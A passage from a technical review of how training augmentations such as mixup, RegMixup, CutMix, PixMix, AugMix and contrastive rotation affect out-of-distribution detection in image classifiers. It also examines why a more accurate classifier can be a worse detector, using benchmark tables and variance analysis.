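In the example with two classes on a line, four fifths of these blends lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and hardly any lie near 0.8. The familiar input at 0.8 is closer to the clean images than to almost all of the blends, so a flexible network can give it a probability near 1 and still give probabilities near one half in the middle. Pinto and colleagues saw this pattern in the WideResNet trained with RegMixup. Entropy was very low near the ends and high in between, which they call an entropy barrier.

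The table gives the AUROC values for WideResNet-28-10, averaged over five runs:

| Known classes | OOD images | Plain | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 |
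| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 |

RegMixup beat plain training in all six comparisons, and in the same six with a ResNet-50. Across the twelve comparisons, RegMixup gained an average of 2.7 points over plain training, while mixup lost an average of 3.3. RegMixup was also more accurate than both plain training and mixup. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet's accuracy was 96.14% with plain training, 97.01% with mixup and 97.46% with RegMixup.

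On ImageNet-1K the differences were small. With ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of OOD photographs, AUROC was 55.97% for plain training, 55.54% for mixup and 57.05% for RegMixup, which are all only slightly above chance. In the CIFAR comparisons, an ensemble of five plain networks beat RegMixup in eight of twelve cases but used five times as much computation.

For most methods, Pinto and colleagues used a score that ranks inputs exactly as energy does, but they used entropy for mixup because the energy-like score worsened its results. This choice favoured mixup, so it cannot explain why mixup did worse. It does complicate the explanation of RegMixup's success, which is based on entropy, because RegMixup was apparently scored, like most methods, by the overall level of its logits.

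RegMixup also seems to improve the features. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Pinto and colleagues compared the spread of features within each class with the distance between classes. In most cases RegMixup produced the most compact and best separated classes, so its benefit probably isn't limited to the final layer.

### RegMixup on other benchmarks

Xiong and colleagues tested RegMixup with a ResNet-18, the max logit score and the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets. The table averages near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. Their mixup models also use CutMix.

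| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.31 | 80.36 | 87.01 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.64 | 75.13 | 85.09 |
| RegMixup | 91.19 | 82.31 | 86.98 |

The gains on CIFAR also appear with a different network and score. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup only matches plain training by AUROC, and its average FPR95 is about a percentage point worse (48.0% compared with 46.9%). It still raises accuracy from 86.37% to 87.58%, so it keeps mixup's benefit while avoiding most of the harm to detection.

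RegMixup's result on ImageNet-1K is slightly better with another score, the maximum softmax probability. Xiong and colleagues list an average AUROC of 81.68%, about a point above the 80.6% that the plain ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5 reaches with the same score. Together, the ImageNet results suggest that RegMixup prevents the drop in detection performance from mixup more reliably than it improves on plain training.

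The ImageNet-200 result also depends on strong mixing. The next table sets RegMixup's average AUROC beside that of ordinary mixup, without CutMix, at the same strengths:

| Mixing strength | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.48 | 81.50 |
| 1 | 84.70 | 82.12 |
| 10 | 81.82 | 86.98 |

Mixing strength affects the two techniques in opposite ways. Adding clean images raises AUROC by about 5 points at a strength of 10 but lowers it by about 5 at 0.2. Xiong and colleagues often use "mixup" to mean mixup and CutMix together, so their RegMixup models may also include pasted patches. But patches alone would not explain the low result at 0.2, because CutMix by itself scored 83.93 at that strength.

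The ImageNet-200 results suggest that adding clean images helps only when the blends are different enough from them. If mixup harmed detection only because the network never trained on clean images, adding them should help at any mixup strength. Pinto and colleagues could not have noticed this problem from their main comparison, because they changed the strength and added the clean images at the same time.

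The example on the line partly explains this. Weak blends lie close to the clean images, so their soft targets conflict with the hard labels there, whereas strong blends do not affect the clean images. But the example does not explain why weak RegMixup is worse than weak mixup. The clean images should move the targets near the ends of the line back towards 1, so detection should fall between that of plain training and mixup. Xiong and colleagues do not explain the lower result.

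CutMix provides another test of the diagnosis. Pinto and colleagues applied CutMix to every training batch, so this network never trained on clean images either, and then trained a version with clean images added. Adding them worsened detection in eight of twelve CIFAR comparisons, so a lack of clean images does not seem to be the main problem with CutMix. The argument about the space between classes may also apply less well to CutMix, because an image with a pasted patch does not lie on the straight line between the two originals.

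The same experiments add to the conflicting evidence on CutMix. Compared with plain training, CutMix raised AUROC in four of six comparisons on CIFAR-100 but in only two of six on CIFAR-10. It lowered AUROC on house numbers from 93.20% to 83.03% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

RegMixup's loss also has no term that requires a clean image to have a larger top logit than a blend. Xiong and colleagues found that RegMixup did not ensure this separation, and AugRevise adds a loss to ensure it.

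RegMixup's largest gains are on images that plainly differ from the known classes. For the two networks trained on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC by 9.6 and 6.2 points on house numbers, but by only 0.2 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 pictures. Xiong's CIFAR results also show larger gains on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, by contrast, blending with outside pictures had its clearest advantage over other methods on OOD images that closely resemble the known classes. House numbers are not obviously "between" any two CIFAR-100 classes, so RegMixup's gains on them are weak evidence that unfamiliar inputs lie where the blends do. A simpler explanation is that training on clean images alongside strong blends teaches the network a more general difference between ordinary and strange pictures.

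## Augmentations that change the image but keep the label

In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, random erasing and TrivialAugment, which leave the label one-hot, did little or no harm to detection. But label-preserving augmentations can harm it in another way, by teaching a model to ignore differences that the detector needs.

### The invariance argument

Suppose a factory trains an inspection model on photographs of sound green bottles and randomly changes the colours of the photographs during training. The model may then pass a bottle that has come out brown. The argument has two premises:

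1. A model that trains on an image and an altered copy with the same label learns to respond alike to both.
2. Some anomalies look like altered copies of normal images.

Let $t(x)$ be the altered copy of a normal image $x$. The detection scores $S(t(x))$ and $S(x)$ are about equal by the first premise. The brown bottle looks like some $t(x)$ by the second premise, so it scores about as high as a green one. If all anomalies were like this, AUROC would be close to 50%.

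The first premise is only approximately true. Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so a network can give the two images the same probabilities but different features, or logits that are all higher or lower by the same amount. A detector that uses the features or the max logit might therefore flag the brown bottle.

These augmentations usually don't make an image of a known class look like one of a new class. For example, changing the colours in a photograph of a known animal doesn't turn it into a photograph of an unseen species, because the two species also differ in shape. Rotating digits is an exception, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A model that has learned to accept rotated 6s will probably accept 9s too, even if it saw no 9s in training.

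The brown bottle is still a bottle, so its colour is a covariate shift. An OOD detector for a classifier with a "bottle" class should accept it, but a defect detector should reject it.

### One alteration in two opposite roles

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, compared training a network to ignore an image alteration with training it to recognise the alteration. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled images from a single CIFAR-10 class and used it to detect images from the other nine. They repeated this for each class and averaged the results.

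The method builds on contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of each training image, and the loss is low when the two copies have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. For a copy with features $z$, a partner $z_+$ that should be similar and others $z_-$ that should not,

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{c(z,z_+)/T}}{e^{c(z,z_+)/T} + \sum_{z_-} e^{c(z,z_-)/T}} ,$$

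where $c$ is the cosine similarity and $T$ is a constant. If a rotated copy serves as $z_+$, the network learns to ignore rotation. If it serves as one of the $z_-$, the network learns to tell rotated images from upright ones. The basic detection score multiplies an image's cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of its feature vector.

With cropping, horizontal flips, colour changes and conversion to grey as the alterations to ignore, AUROC was 87.9%. Adding one more alteration gave these results:

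| Added alteration | Network learns to ignore it | Network learns to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanked-out patch (Cutout) | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Edge filter | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Shuffled pieces | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 |

All six alterations worked better when the network learned to recognise them, and for rotation the difference was nearly 18 points. Some of that difference comes from also training the network to predict each image's rotation. Without this extra task, AUROC with rotation was 91.6%.

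The invariance argument doesn't fully explain why ignoring rotation did so much harm, because classes such as horses and aeroplanes differ by more than rotation. Orientation probably helps to separate classes in natural photographs, where the sky is usually at the top, and rotation-invariant features lose that information.

Training the network to ignore colour, by contrast, improved detection. When Tack and colleagues removed the colour changes from the basic recipe, AUROC fell from 87.9% to 78.8%, and removing the conversion to grey lowered it to 78.4%. Invariance therefore doesn't always hide anomalies. The losses would probably be smaller in an ordinary classifier, because a contrastive network has no labels and learns only from the altered copies.

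Tack and colleagues suggest choosing which alteration the network should recognise by measuring how well the basic model already separates altered images from originals. Rotation and shuffled pieces were the easiest to separate, with AUROC values of 85.2% and 83.8%, and they also improved detection the most. The measure predicted gains less reliably for the other four alterations. Cutout was the third easiest to separate, at 79.5%, but raised detection by only 0.6 points.

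The best choice also depends on the data. A rotated photograph of a texture is still an ordinary photograph of that texture. When Tack and colleagues trained a model on textures and tested it on textiles, learning to recognise rotation made detection worse, while learning to recognise noise improved it.

A version of CSI for labelled data treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate label. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 85.8% to 90.5% and accuracy from 93.0% to 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results when they included CSI in OpenOOD v1.5. On CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC was 89.5%, about 1.5 points above the softmax baseline, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.2%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 61.6% and far-OOD AUROC from 77.8% to 66.3%.

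In the same benchmark, training a classifier to also predict rotation raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 80.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Matching the alteration to the anomaly

Many anomaly detectors use altered images as stand-ins for anomalies. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, studied when this works, using three detectors and 420 tasks. In 60 tasks, they made the anomalies by cutting patches out of normal images, flipping the images or inverting their colours. In the other 360, one class of a dataset counted as normal and another as anomalous.

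One of the detectors is a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives an altered image and learns to output the original. With $f$ for the network, training minimises

$$\lVert f(t(x)) - x \rVert^2 .$$

In use, the detector computes $\lVert f(x) - x \rVert^2$ and flags an image if its output differs too much from its input. Another detector, DeepSAD, gathers the features of normal images around a centre and pushes those of altered images away from it. The third learns to predict which alteration an image has received. On CIFAR-10 images, the autoencoder had these AUROC values:

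| Alteration in training | Anomaly: missing patch | Anomaly: flipped | Anomaly: inverted colours | Anomaly: another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 97.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Flipping | 77.1 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| Inverted colours | 74.6 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 69.0 |

In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, all three detectors did best on the artificial anomalies when trained with the same alteration that had produced them. Training with a poorly matched alteration often made a detector worse than training with none, so adding more alterations is not a safe default.

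Invariance in the network's output hides an anomaly only if the detection score is also invariant. The autoencoder learns to give the same output for an image and its altered copy, but its score is the difference between input and output. Given a bottle with inverted colours, it outputs one with normal colours, so the difference is large and the altered copy is easier to detect.

The digits 6 and 9 are a real example. With 6 as the normal class in photographs of house numbers, an ordinary autoencoder detected 9s with an AUROC of 54.9%, while one trained to undo rotation reached 90.3%.

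The strength of the alteration also matters. In the tasks with missing patches, the patches were on average 19% as wide as the image. Training with patches up to 40% as wide improved the autoencoder, but patches of 60% or more made it worse than training without any.

An alteration that helps on average can still harm the detection of particular anomalies. With aeroplanes as the normal class and rotated aeroplanes as artificial anomalies, DeepSAD got better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which it had detected easily without augmentation. A factory that tunes its detector on known defects could similarly make it less sensitive to others.

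For small industrial defects such as scratches and cracks, Yoo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which cutting and pasting small patches gave an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 73.1% for rotation. In their own 360 tasks, where the anomalies were new classes, rotation and flipping worked best, while random colour changes lowered the results of both the autoencoder and DeepSAD. This is consistent with Tack's results, where colour changes helped when the model was trained to ignore them, since a recoloured aeroplane is still a useful example of an aeroplane and a poor stand-in for a new class such as a bird.

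### Fractals with the original label

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training images with other pictures but keeps the original label, so its results bear on whether mixup harms detection by blending the images or by blending the labels. The set of other pictures contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. None of these pictures belongs to a class.

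For each training image, the program first applies an ordinary alteration with probability one half. It then runs zero to four rounds of mixing. In each round, it combines the current image with either a picture from the set or a freshly altered copy of the training image, by addition or multiplication.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer WideResNet on the CIFAR datasets and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC averaged over their OOD datasets:

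| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 91.4 | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| AugMix | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, mixup lowers AUROC and PixMix raises it. AugMix, which adds no outside images, raises AUROC by more than four points on ImageNet-1K and seven on CIFAR-100 but lowers it by almost three on CIFAR-10.

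PixMix made strange pictures easier to detect, which Hendrycks and colleagues call surprising. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the original label, so the model is trained to treat strange-looking pictures as familiar ones. By the invariance argument, this should have made such pictures harder to detect.

Another experiment comes close to the missing test of mixup with hard labels. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the fractals and feature visualisations with 300,000 ordinary photographs from the internet. AUROC on CIFAR-100 was still 86.2%, compared with 77.7% for plain training. Blending in real photographs therefore doesn't have to harm detection if the label stays the same.

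However, the comparison with mixup isn't controlled. PixMix leaves a fifth of images unmixed, so the network still trains on some clean pictures, and the photographs come from outside the training set. Soft labels also don't always hurt detection. Combining PixMix with CutMix, which uses soft labels, gave an AUROC of 89.5% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PixMix alone, although a second metric that depends on how many alarms are correct fell by 2.3 points.

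The choice of OOD datasets also benefits PixMix. Three of the seven consist of synthetic images (two kinds of noise and computer-generated blobs). The results for each dataset come from an experiment with Places365 scenes as ID data, in which PixMix raised average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%. AUROC on the three synthetic datasets rose to 100%, from between 42% and 72%, and these increases account for about 84% of the average gain. On 69 unseen scene categories, the closest test of new classes, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%.

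### AugMix and other augmentations in OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 has no synthetic noise among its OOD datasets, and there the advantage of PixMix nearly disappears. Zhang and colleagues tested PixMix and AugMix along with three other label-preserving augmentations. RandAugment combines several random alterations, StyleAugment repaints photographs in other visual styles, and DeepAugment passes them through distorted image-processing networks. The AUROC values are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, where MSP stands for the maximum softmax probability:

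| Training | Accuracy | MSP, near | MSP, far | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.18 | 76.02 | 85.23 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 | 85.73 | 78.21 | 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 | 85.27 | 79.81 | 95.01 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 | 86.67 | 82.16 | 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 76.67 | 86.26 | 79.14 | 93.90 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 | 85.63 | 78.92 | 92.17 |

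PixMix improves detection by less than a point with the softmax probability and worsens it by 3.6 points on far-OOD images with ASH. AugMix improves every result, with a gain of four points on near-OOD images with ASH. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting near-OOD score was the highest of any method they tested on ImageNet-1K.

They conclude that augmentations often help detection and combine well with stronger scores. This holds more often on ImageNet-1K than on ImageNet-200. With ReAct included, the five augmentations beat plain training in 20 of 30 comparisons on ImageNet-1K, but in only 8 of 20 on ImageNet-200. Only AugMix improved all ten results across the two datasets. On ImageNet-200, StyleAugment and DeepAugment lowered accuracy and every AUROC value.

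Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the gains. Classifiers often rely on spurious features, such as fine patterns that tend to appear with a class but don't define it, so they can respond strongly to an OOD image that contains such a pattern. Augmentations disturb these patterns but keep the label, which pushes the network towards features that belong to the class. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits Tack's finding that a network detects new classes better when it ignores colour.

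It is also compatible with the invariance argument, because in both, augmentation makes a network ignore some property of the image. Ignoring colour helps when colour is a misleading clue to the class but hurts when it is the only sign of the anomaly.

In the full-spectrum test, a detector scores higher if it ignores corruption and changes of style. With SHE, a score that compares an image's features with those of training images, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 61.2% to 69.7%. All five augmentations improved near-OOD detection with this score. On far-OOD images, AugMix made no difference and RandAugment lowered AUROC by more than six points. Zhang and colleagues leave explaining this to later work.

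### Softer labels for strange-looking copies only

Strong augmentation can distort an image so much that a network no longer recognises it, even though a person still would. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *ReSmooth*, keep such images in training but smooth their labels. They first train a network with only cropping and flipping and compute its loss on the more strongly altered images. The logarithms of the losses form roughly two bell-shaped groups, so each altered image gets a probability of belonging to the high-loss group, $P_{\text{odd}}(x)$. A second network then trains with a separate smoothing strength for each image:

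$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_{\max}\, P_{\text{odd}}(x)$$

This follows the paper's description. Its printed formula uses the probability that the image is ID, which would give ordinary-looking images the most smoothing.

A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 78.84% accuracy with RandAugment alone, 80.16% with the best uniform smoothing and 80.98% with ReSmooth. Shuffling the smoothing strengths among the images reduced accuracy to 80.02%, so the gain depends on which images get the softer labels. For images rotated by large angles, Wang and colleagues skip the first network and smooth all the labels. Rotation alone lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 76.67%, and smoothing raised it to 78.23%.

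ReSmooth might harm detection less than ordinary label smoothing, which trains the network to spread its probability across classes on every familiar image. ReSmooth trains it to do so mostly on images that look unfamiliar, much as outlier exposure does. But Wang and colleagues measured only classification accuracy, so the benefit for detection is a conjecture.

### Choosing a role for each alteration

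How to use an altered image in training depends on how the detector should treat a real input that looks like it. For example, evening light in a factory may give every bottle a yellow cast. If the detector should accept photographs taken in that light, training on copies with mild colour changes and their original labels adds useful variety.

If brown glass is a defect, training with colour changes strong enough to make green glass look brown can cause the detector to miss it. The factory can leave out these changes or limit them to the range its lighting produces. It can also use strongly recoloured bottles as artificial outliers, which should help most if real defects look similar. If it does, it needs to check that the detector still catches other defects, because DeepSAD became worse at detecting cars and trucks when it trained on rotated aeroplanes.

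A good artificial outlier for detecting new classes is close to the training images but clearly not one of them. Rotated photographs of objects often fit this description, but rotated textures don't. An alteration that looks drastic to a person therefore doesn't always produce a good outlier.

Choosing an alteration is harder if nobody knows what the anomalies will look like. In *DSV*, Yoo et al. propose a measure that estimates, without labels, how well an alteration matches the anomalies in the test data. On 21 tasks, it selected better detectors than a range of other selection methods. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) adjusts the alteration's settings, such as the size of a patch, during training to match unlabelled validation data. It reports significantly better results than detectors with manually chosen settings on 41 tasks.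 Both methods need images that already include some of the anomalies, so they can't prepare a detector for a defect that hasn't occurred yet.

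## Why a more accurate model can be a worse detector

Researchers have long expected more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting OOD inputs, and several large studies support this. The torchvision upgrade, however, raised accuracy but worsened detection. Both results can be right, because only some of the ways to make a model more accurate also improve detection.

### The evidence that accuracy helps

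Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network on some classes of a dataset and treated the rest as unknown. They used six known and four unknown classes for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 20 known and 180 unknown classes for Tiny ImageNet. They compared the maximum softmax probability with two versions of ARPL, a method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space representing everything outside that class. They repeated each test with five different splits of the classes. The Pearson correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

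That correlation probably overstates the link between accuracy and detection, because it combines datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. The correlation could therefore be high even if more accurate classifiers were no better at detection within any single dataset.

Their ImageNet experiment avoids this problem. They tested published networks from five families, including ResNet, EfficientNet and vision transformers, all of which sort photographs into the same thousand classes, on two sets of a thousand other ImageNet categories. The correlation was 0.88 for categories similar to the known classes and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both sets.

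Vaze and colleagues then improved the plain baseline with longer training, better augmentation, label smoothing and the max logit score. The improved baseline achieved the best published results on four of six open-set benchmarks. This overall improvement doesn't show that label smoothing itself helped, and the examples they give of individual gains are longer training, better augmentation and ensembling.

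*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, 2023) extended the comparison to 525 pretrained classifiers and OOD classes of varying difficulty. More accurate models tended to detect OOD classes better, as did models that ranked their right answers above their wrong ones. Knowledge distillation consistently improved detection, and some vision transformers beat every other kind of model.

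Vaze and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and detection through calibration. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A classifier with lower test error should come closer to those probabilities, so its low confidence should more reliably indicate that a prediction may be wrong. If unfamiliar inputs also receive low confidence, the more accurate classifier detects them better.

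The last step is weak because calibration only concerns inputs like the training data. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give any answer at all on aeroplanes. The position paper *Position* makes this objection to all detectors built on supervised classifiers, arguing that training on the known classes alone does not teach a classifier to recognise anything else.

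An earlier step in the argument also fails with soft labels, because training on them can raise accuracy while moving the predicted probabilities away from the true ones.

### How mistakes link accuracy to detection

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. AUROC is an average over pairs of ID and OOD images, and some of the ID images are ones that the classifier gets wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy,

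$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}} ,$$

where the two terms compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. Suppose a detector separates OOD images from right answers with an AUROC of 90% and from wrong answers with an AUROC of 50%. With a classifier that is 95% accurate, its overall AUROC is 88%. With one that is 60% accurate, it is 74%, although the detector is no worse on either kind of image.

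Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, found this pattern in classifiers trained with wrong labels. They trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels, some clean and others with 9% to 40% wrong. They used three random seeds and saved two versions of each run, then tested 20 detection scores on the resulting 396 classifiers.

OOD detection followed accuracy most closely when the score was the maximum softmax probability, and generally less closely when the score used earlier layers. The maximum softmax probability often separated misclassified in-distribution images from OOD images no better than chance, however accurate the classifier was. Its AUROC still rises with accuracy, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes for the score to confuse with OOD images.

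*One Model, Many Behaviors*, a study of 21 detection scores by Krumpl and colleagues, reports that when softmax probability was the score, ImageNet classifiers had an average AUROC of 90.7% for images they classified correctly and 67.7% for images they misclassified. If both figures stayed fixed, each percentage point of accuracy would add about 0.23 points to the overall AUROC. The newer torchvision ResNet-50 is 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the old one, which would add about one point of AUROC. A training recipe that harms detection in some other way can easily cancel that gain.

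The gain is even smaller for other scores. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 89.1% for right answers and 84.0% for wrong ones, so a percentage point of accuracy would add only 0.05 percentage points of AUROC. GRAM compares correlations between features at several depths of the network with those seen in training. Its AUROC was 89.7% for both groups, so extra accuracy would add nothing. In the mixup and CutMix models, the difference in AUROC between right and wrong answers almost disappeared for every score.

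The experiments with wrong labels are also relevant to label smoothing. If 9% of the labels in a ten-class dataset change at random to one of the other classes, the average target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Label smoothing at strength 0.1 gives exactly these targets. The two methods differ slightly in practice, because a network can memorise individual wrong labels.

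Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this amount of random noise on CIFAR-10 and reported the best classifier for each score and set of labels. With max logit as the score, AUROC fell from 91.3% with clean labels to 81.6% with random errors. With the nearest-neighbour score, it again fell less, from 93.6% to 90.1%.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain these losses. When the same share of labels was wrong, human annotators' errors and errors added at random led to similar accuracy, but the random errors usually harmed detection more. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors fall mostly on certain kinds of image, so the network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident about the rest. Random errors lower its confidence on all familiar images, as does label smoothing.

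### Fifty-six versions of one network

Comparing different architectures can hide the harm that a training recipe does to detection. In an invented example, a small network trained with a plain recipe has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 80%, and a large one has 80% and 88%. A new recipe raises the accuracy of each by two percentage points and lowers its AUROC by three. Across the four models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is still 0.85 because the large network is better at both tasks, even though the more accurate version of each network is the worse detector.

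Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K. One is the original plain model. Another 22 were trained with various augmentations, ten with improved recipes such as torchvision's, and seven first learned features with contrastive or self-supervised methods. Fifteen more come from experiments in adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the training images to make the network misclassify them. The last model has fixed random filters in many of its layers.

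For each model, they tested 21 detection scores on eight OOD datasets: the five ImageNet-1K test sets from OpenOOD v1.5, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as "extreme" OOD data, and a set of synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. They also tuned each score's settings separately for each model, so if a score fails on a modern model, the reason isn't that its settings were chosen for an older one.

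Detection improved with accuracy up to the plain model's 76.19% and then declined slightly. Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by detection, was 0.38 for models less accurate than the plain model and −0.08 for those at least as accurate. Over all models, it was 0.04.

The rise comes mainly from adversarially trained models, which make up most of the low-accuracy range. Stronger perturbations during training reduce both accuracy and detection, and the most extreme model has an accuracy of 54.55% and an average AUROC of 70.62%. These results show that severe damage to a classifier also harms detection, but they don't show that every improvement to a classifier helps.

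The correlation of −0.08 is weak. Rank by accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank by AUROC. The p-value is very small only because the calculation uses thousands of AUROC values, 168 from each model, and values from the same model are not independent evidence about training recipes.

Pooling the values in this way also obscures the trend, because AUROC varies widely between scores and OOD datasets. The supplement by Krumpl and colleagues lists an average AUROC for each model. Spearman's correlation between accuracy and these averages is −0.58 for the 27 models that are at least as accurate as the plain one, and 0.96 for the 15 adversarially trained models. The decline at high accuracy is therefore clearer than in the pooled correlation of −0.08, at least for detection averaged over many scores.

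Even so, accuracy itself doesn't seem to cause the decline, and the training recipe matters much more. The ten improved recipes give worse detection on average than most of the augmentations, but among those ten the correlation between accuracy and detection is only −0.16. Eight of the 56 models have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, yet their average AUROC ranges from 79.0% to 89.7%. Two versions of one improved recipe, with accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15%, differ by nine points in average AUROC.

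### What the individual recipes cost

The next table gives the results for the techniques discussed earlier. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 21 scores and eight OOD datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar images.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 | 3.62 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 | 20.40 |
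| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 | 18.79 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 | 45.87 | 2.94 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 | 1.88 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 | 1.49 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18 | 87.29 | 46.45 | 2.19 |

The CutMix model is the most accurate in the table but the worst detector, scoring 9.4 points below the plain model on detection. Mixup loses 4.9 points. Xiong and colleagues also found a larger loss from CutMix than from mixup on ImageNet-200, so the gain that *CutMix* reported on CIFAR-100 looks increasingly like a special case. RegMixup loses only 0.9 points, but it is just half a percentage point more accurate than the plain model.

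AugMix improves both accuracy and detection. Only one other model of the 55 beats the plain one in average AUROC. It uses AutoAugment, which also preserves labels and chooses its image alterations by an automatic search. PixMix loses one to two points. Most label-preserving techniques stay within about two points of the plain model, but mixup and CutMix lose more.

Differences of a point or less need caution because the table has only one trained network per row. The supplement gives a standard deviation of about ten points for the plain model, but this measures the spread across detection scores and OOD datasets, not how much the average would change with retraining. Two other entries in the supplement, StyleAugment and a network trained partly on restyled photographs, have identical accuracy and calibration error and are probably the same network. Their AUROC values differ by 0.01 points,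 so repeating the measurement adds almost no error, and the uncertainty comes from training.

Calibration doesn't reliably predict detection either. The newer torchvision model is poor at both, with a calibration error of 41% and an AUROC of 74.3%, the lowest of any model without adversarial training. But a model trained with one of the improved recipes has a calibration error of 3.0%, which is better than the plain model's, and an AUROC 5.6 points lower than the plain model's. Across all models, the correlation between calibration error and AUROC is −0.17, and it comes mostly from adversarial training.

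### Matching the detector to the model

The 21 detection scores respond differently to the same training recipe, and averaging over them hides these differences. Krumpl and colleagues measured the differences with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among the model, the detection score, the category of OOD data and their combinations.

A small invented example shows what a combination, or interaction, means here:

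| Detector | Plain model | CutMix model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Q | 85 | 83 | 84 |
| Average | 87.5 | 76.5 | 82 |

The plain model averages 5.5 points above the overall average of 82, and detector P averages 2 points below it. If the two effects added up, P would score 85.5 on the plain model. It scores 90, and the extra 4.5 points are the interaction. On the CutMix model, P scores 4.5 points less than the sum of the effects. In this example the interaction accounts for 37% of the variance, the choice of model for 56% and the choice of detector for 7%.

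In the real data the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2 |
| Model and score together | 21.1 |
| Model | 9.7 |
| Three-way combination | 8.7 |
| Score | 7.1 |
| Score and OOD category together | 5.3 |
| Model and OOD category together | 3.4 |
| Unexplained | 10.6 |

The category of OOD data accounts for the largest share of the variation in results, as expected, because some datasets are much harder than others. The interaction between model and score is second, and is larger than the separate effects of model and score combined. The ranking of detectors on one model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

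The measured interaction between model and score is about eight times as large as the unexplained variation would produce by chance across the 1,176 model-score pairs. When the analysis leaves out one OOD category at a time, the interaction's share of the variance never falls below 16%. It grows to about a third without near-OOD data, which are hard for every score.

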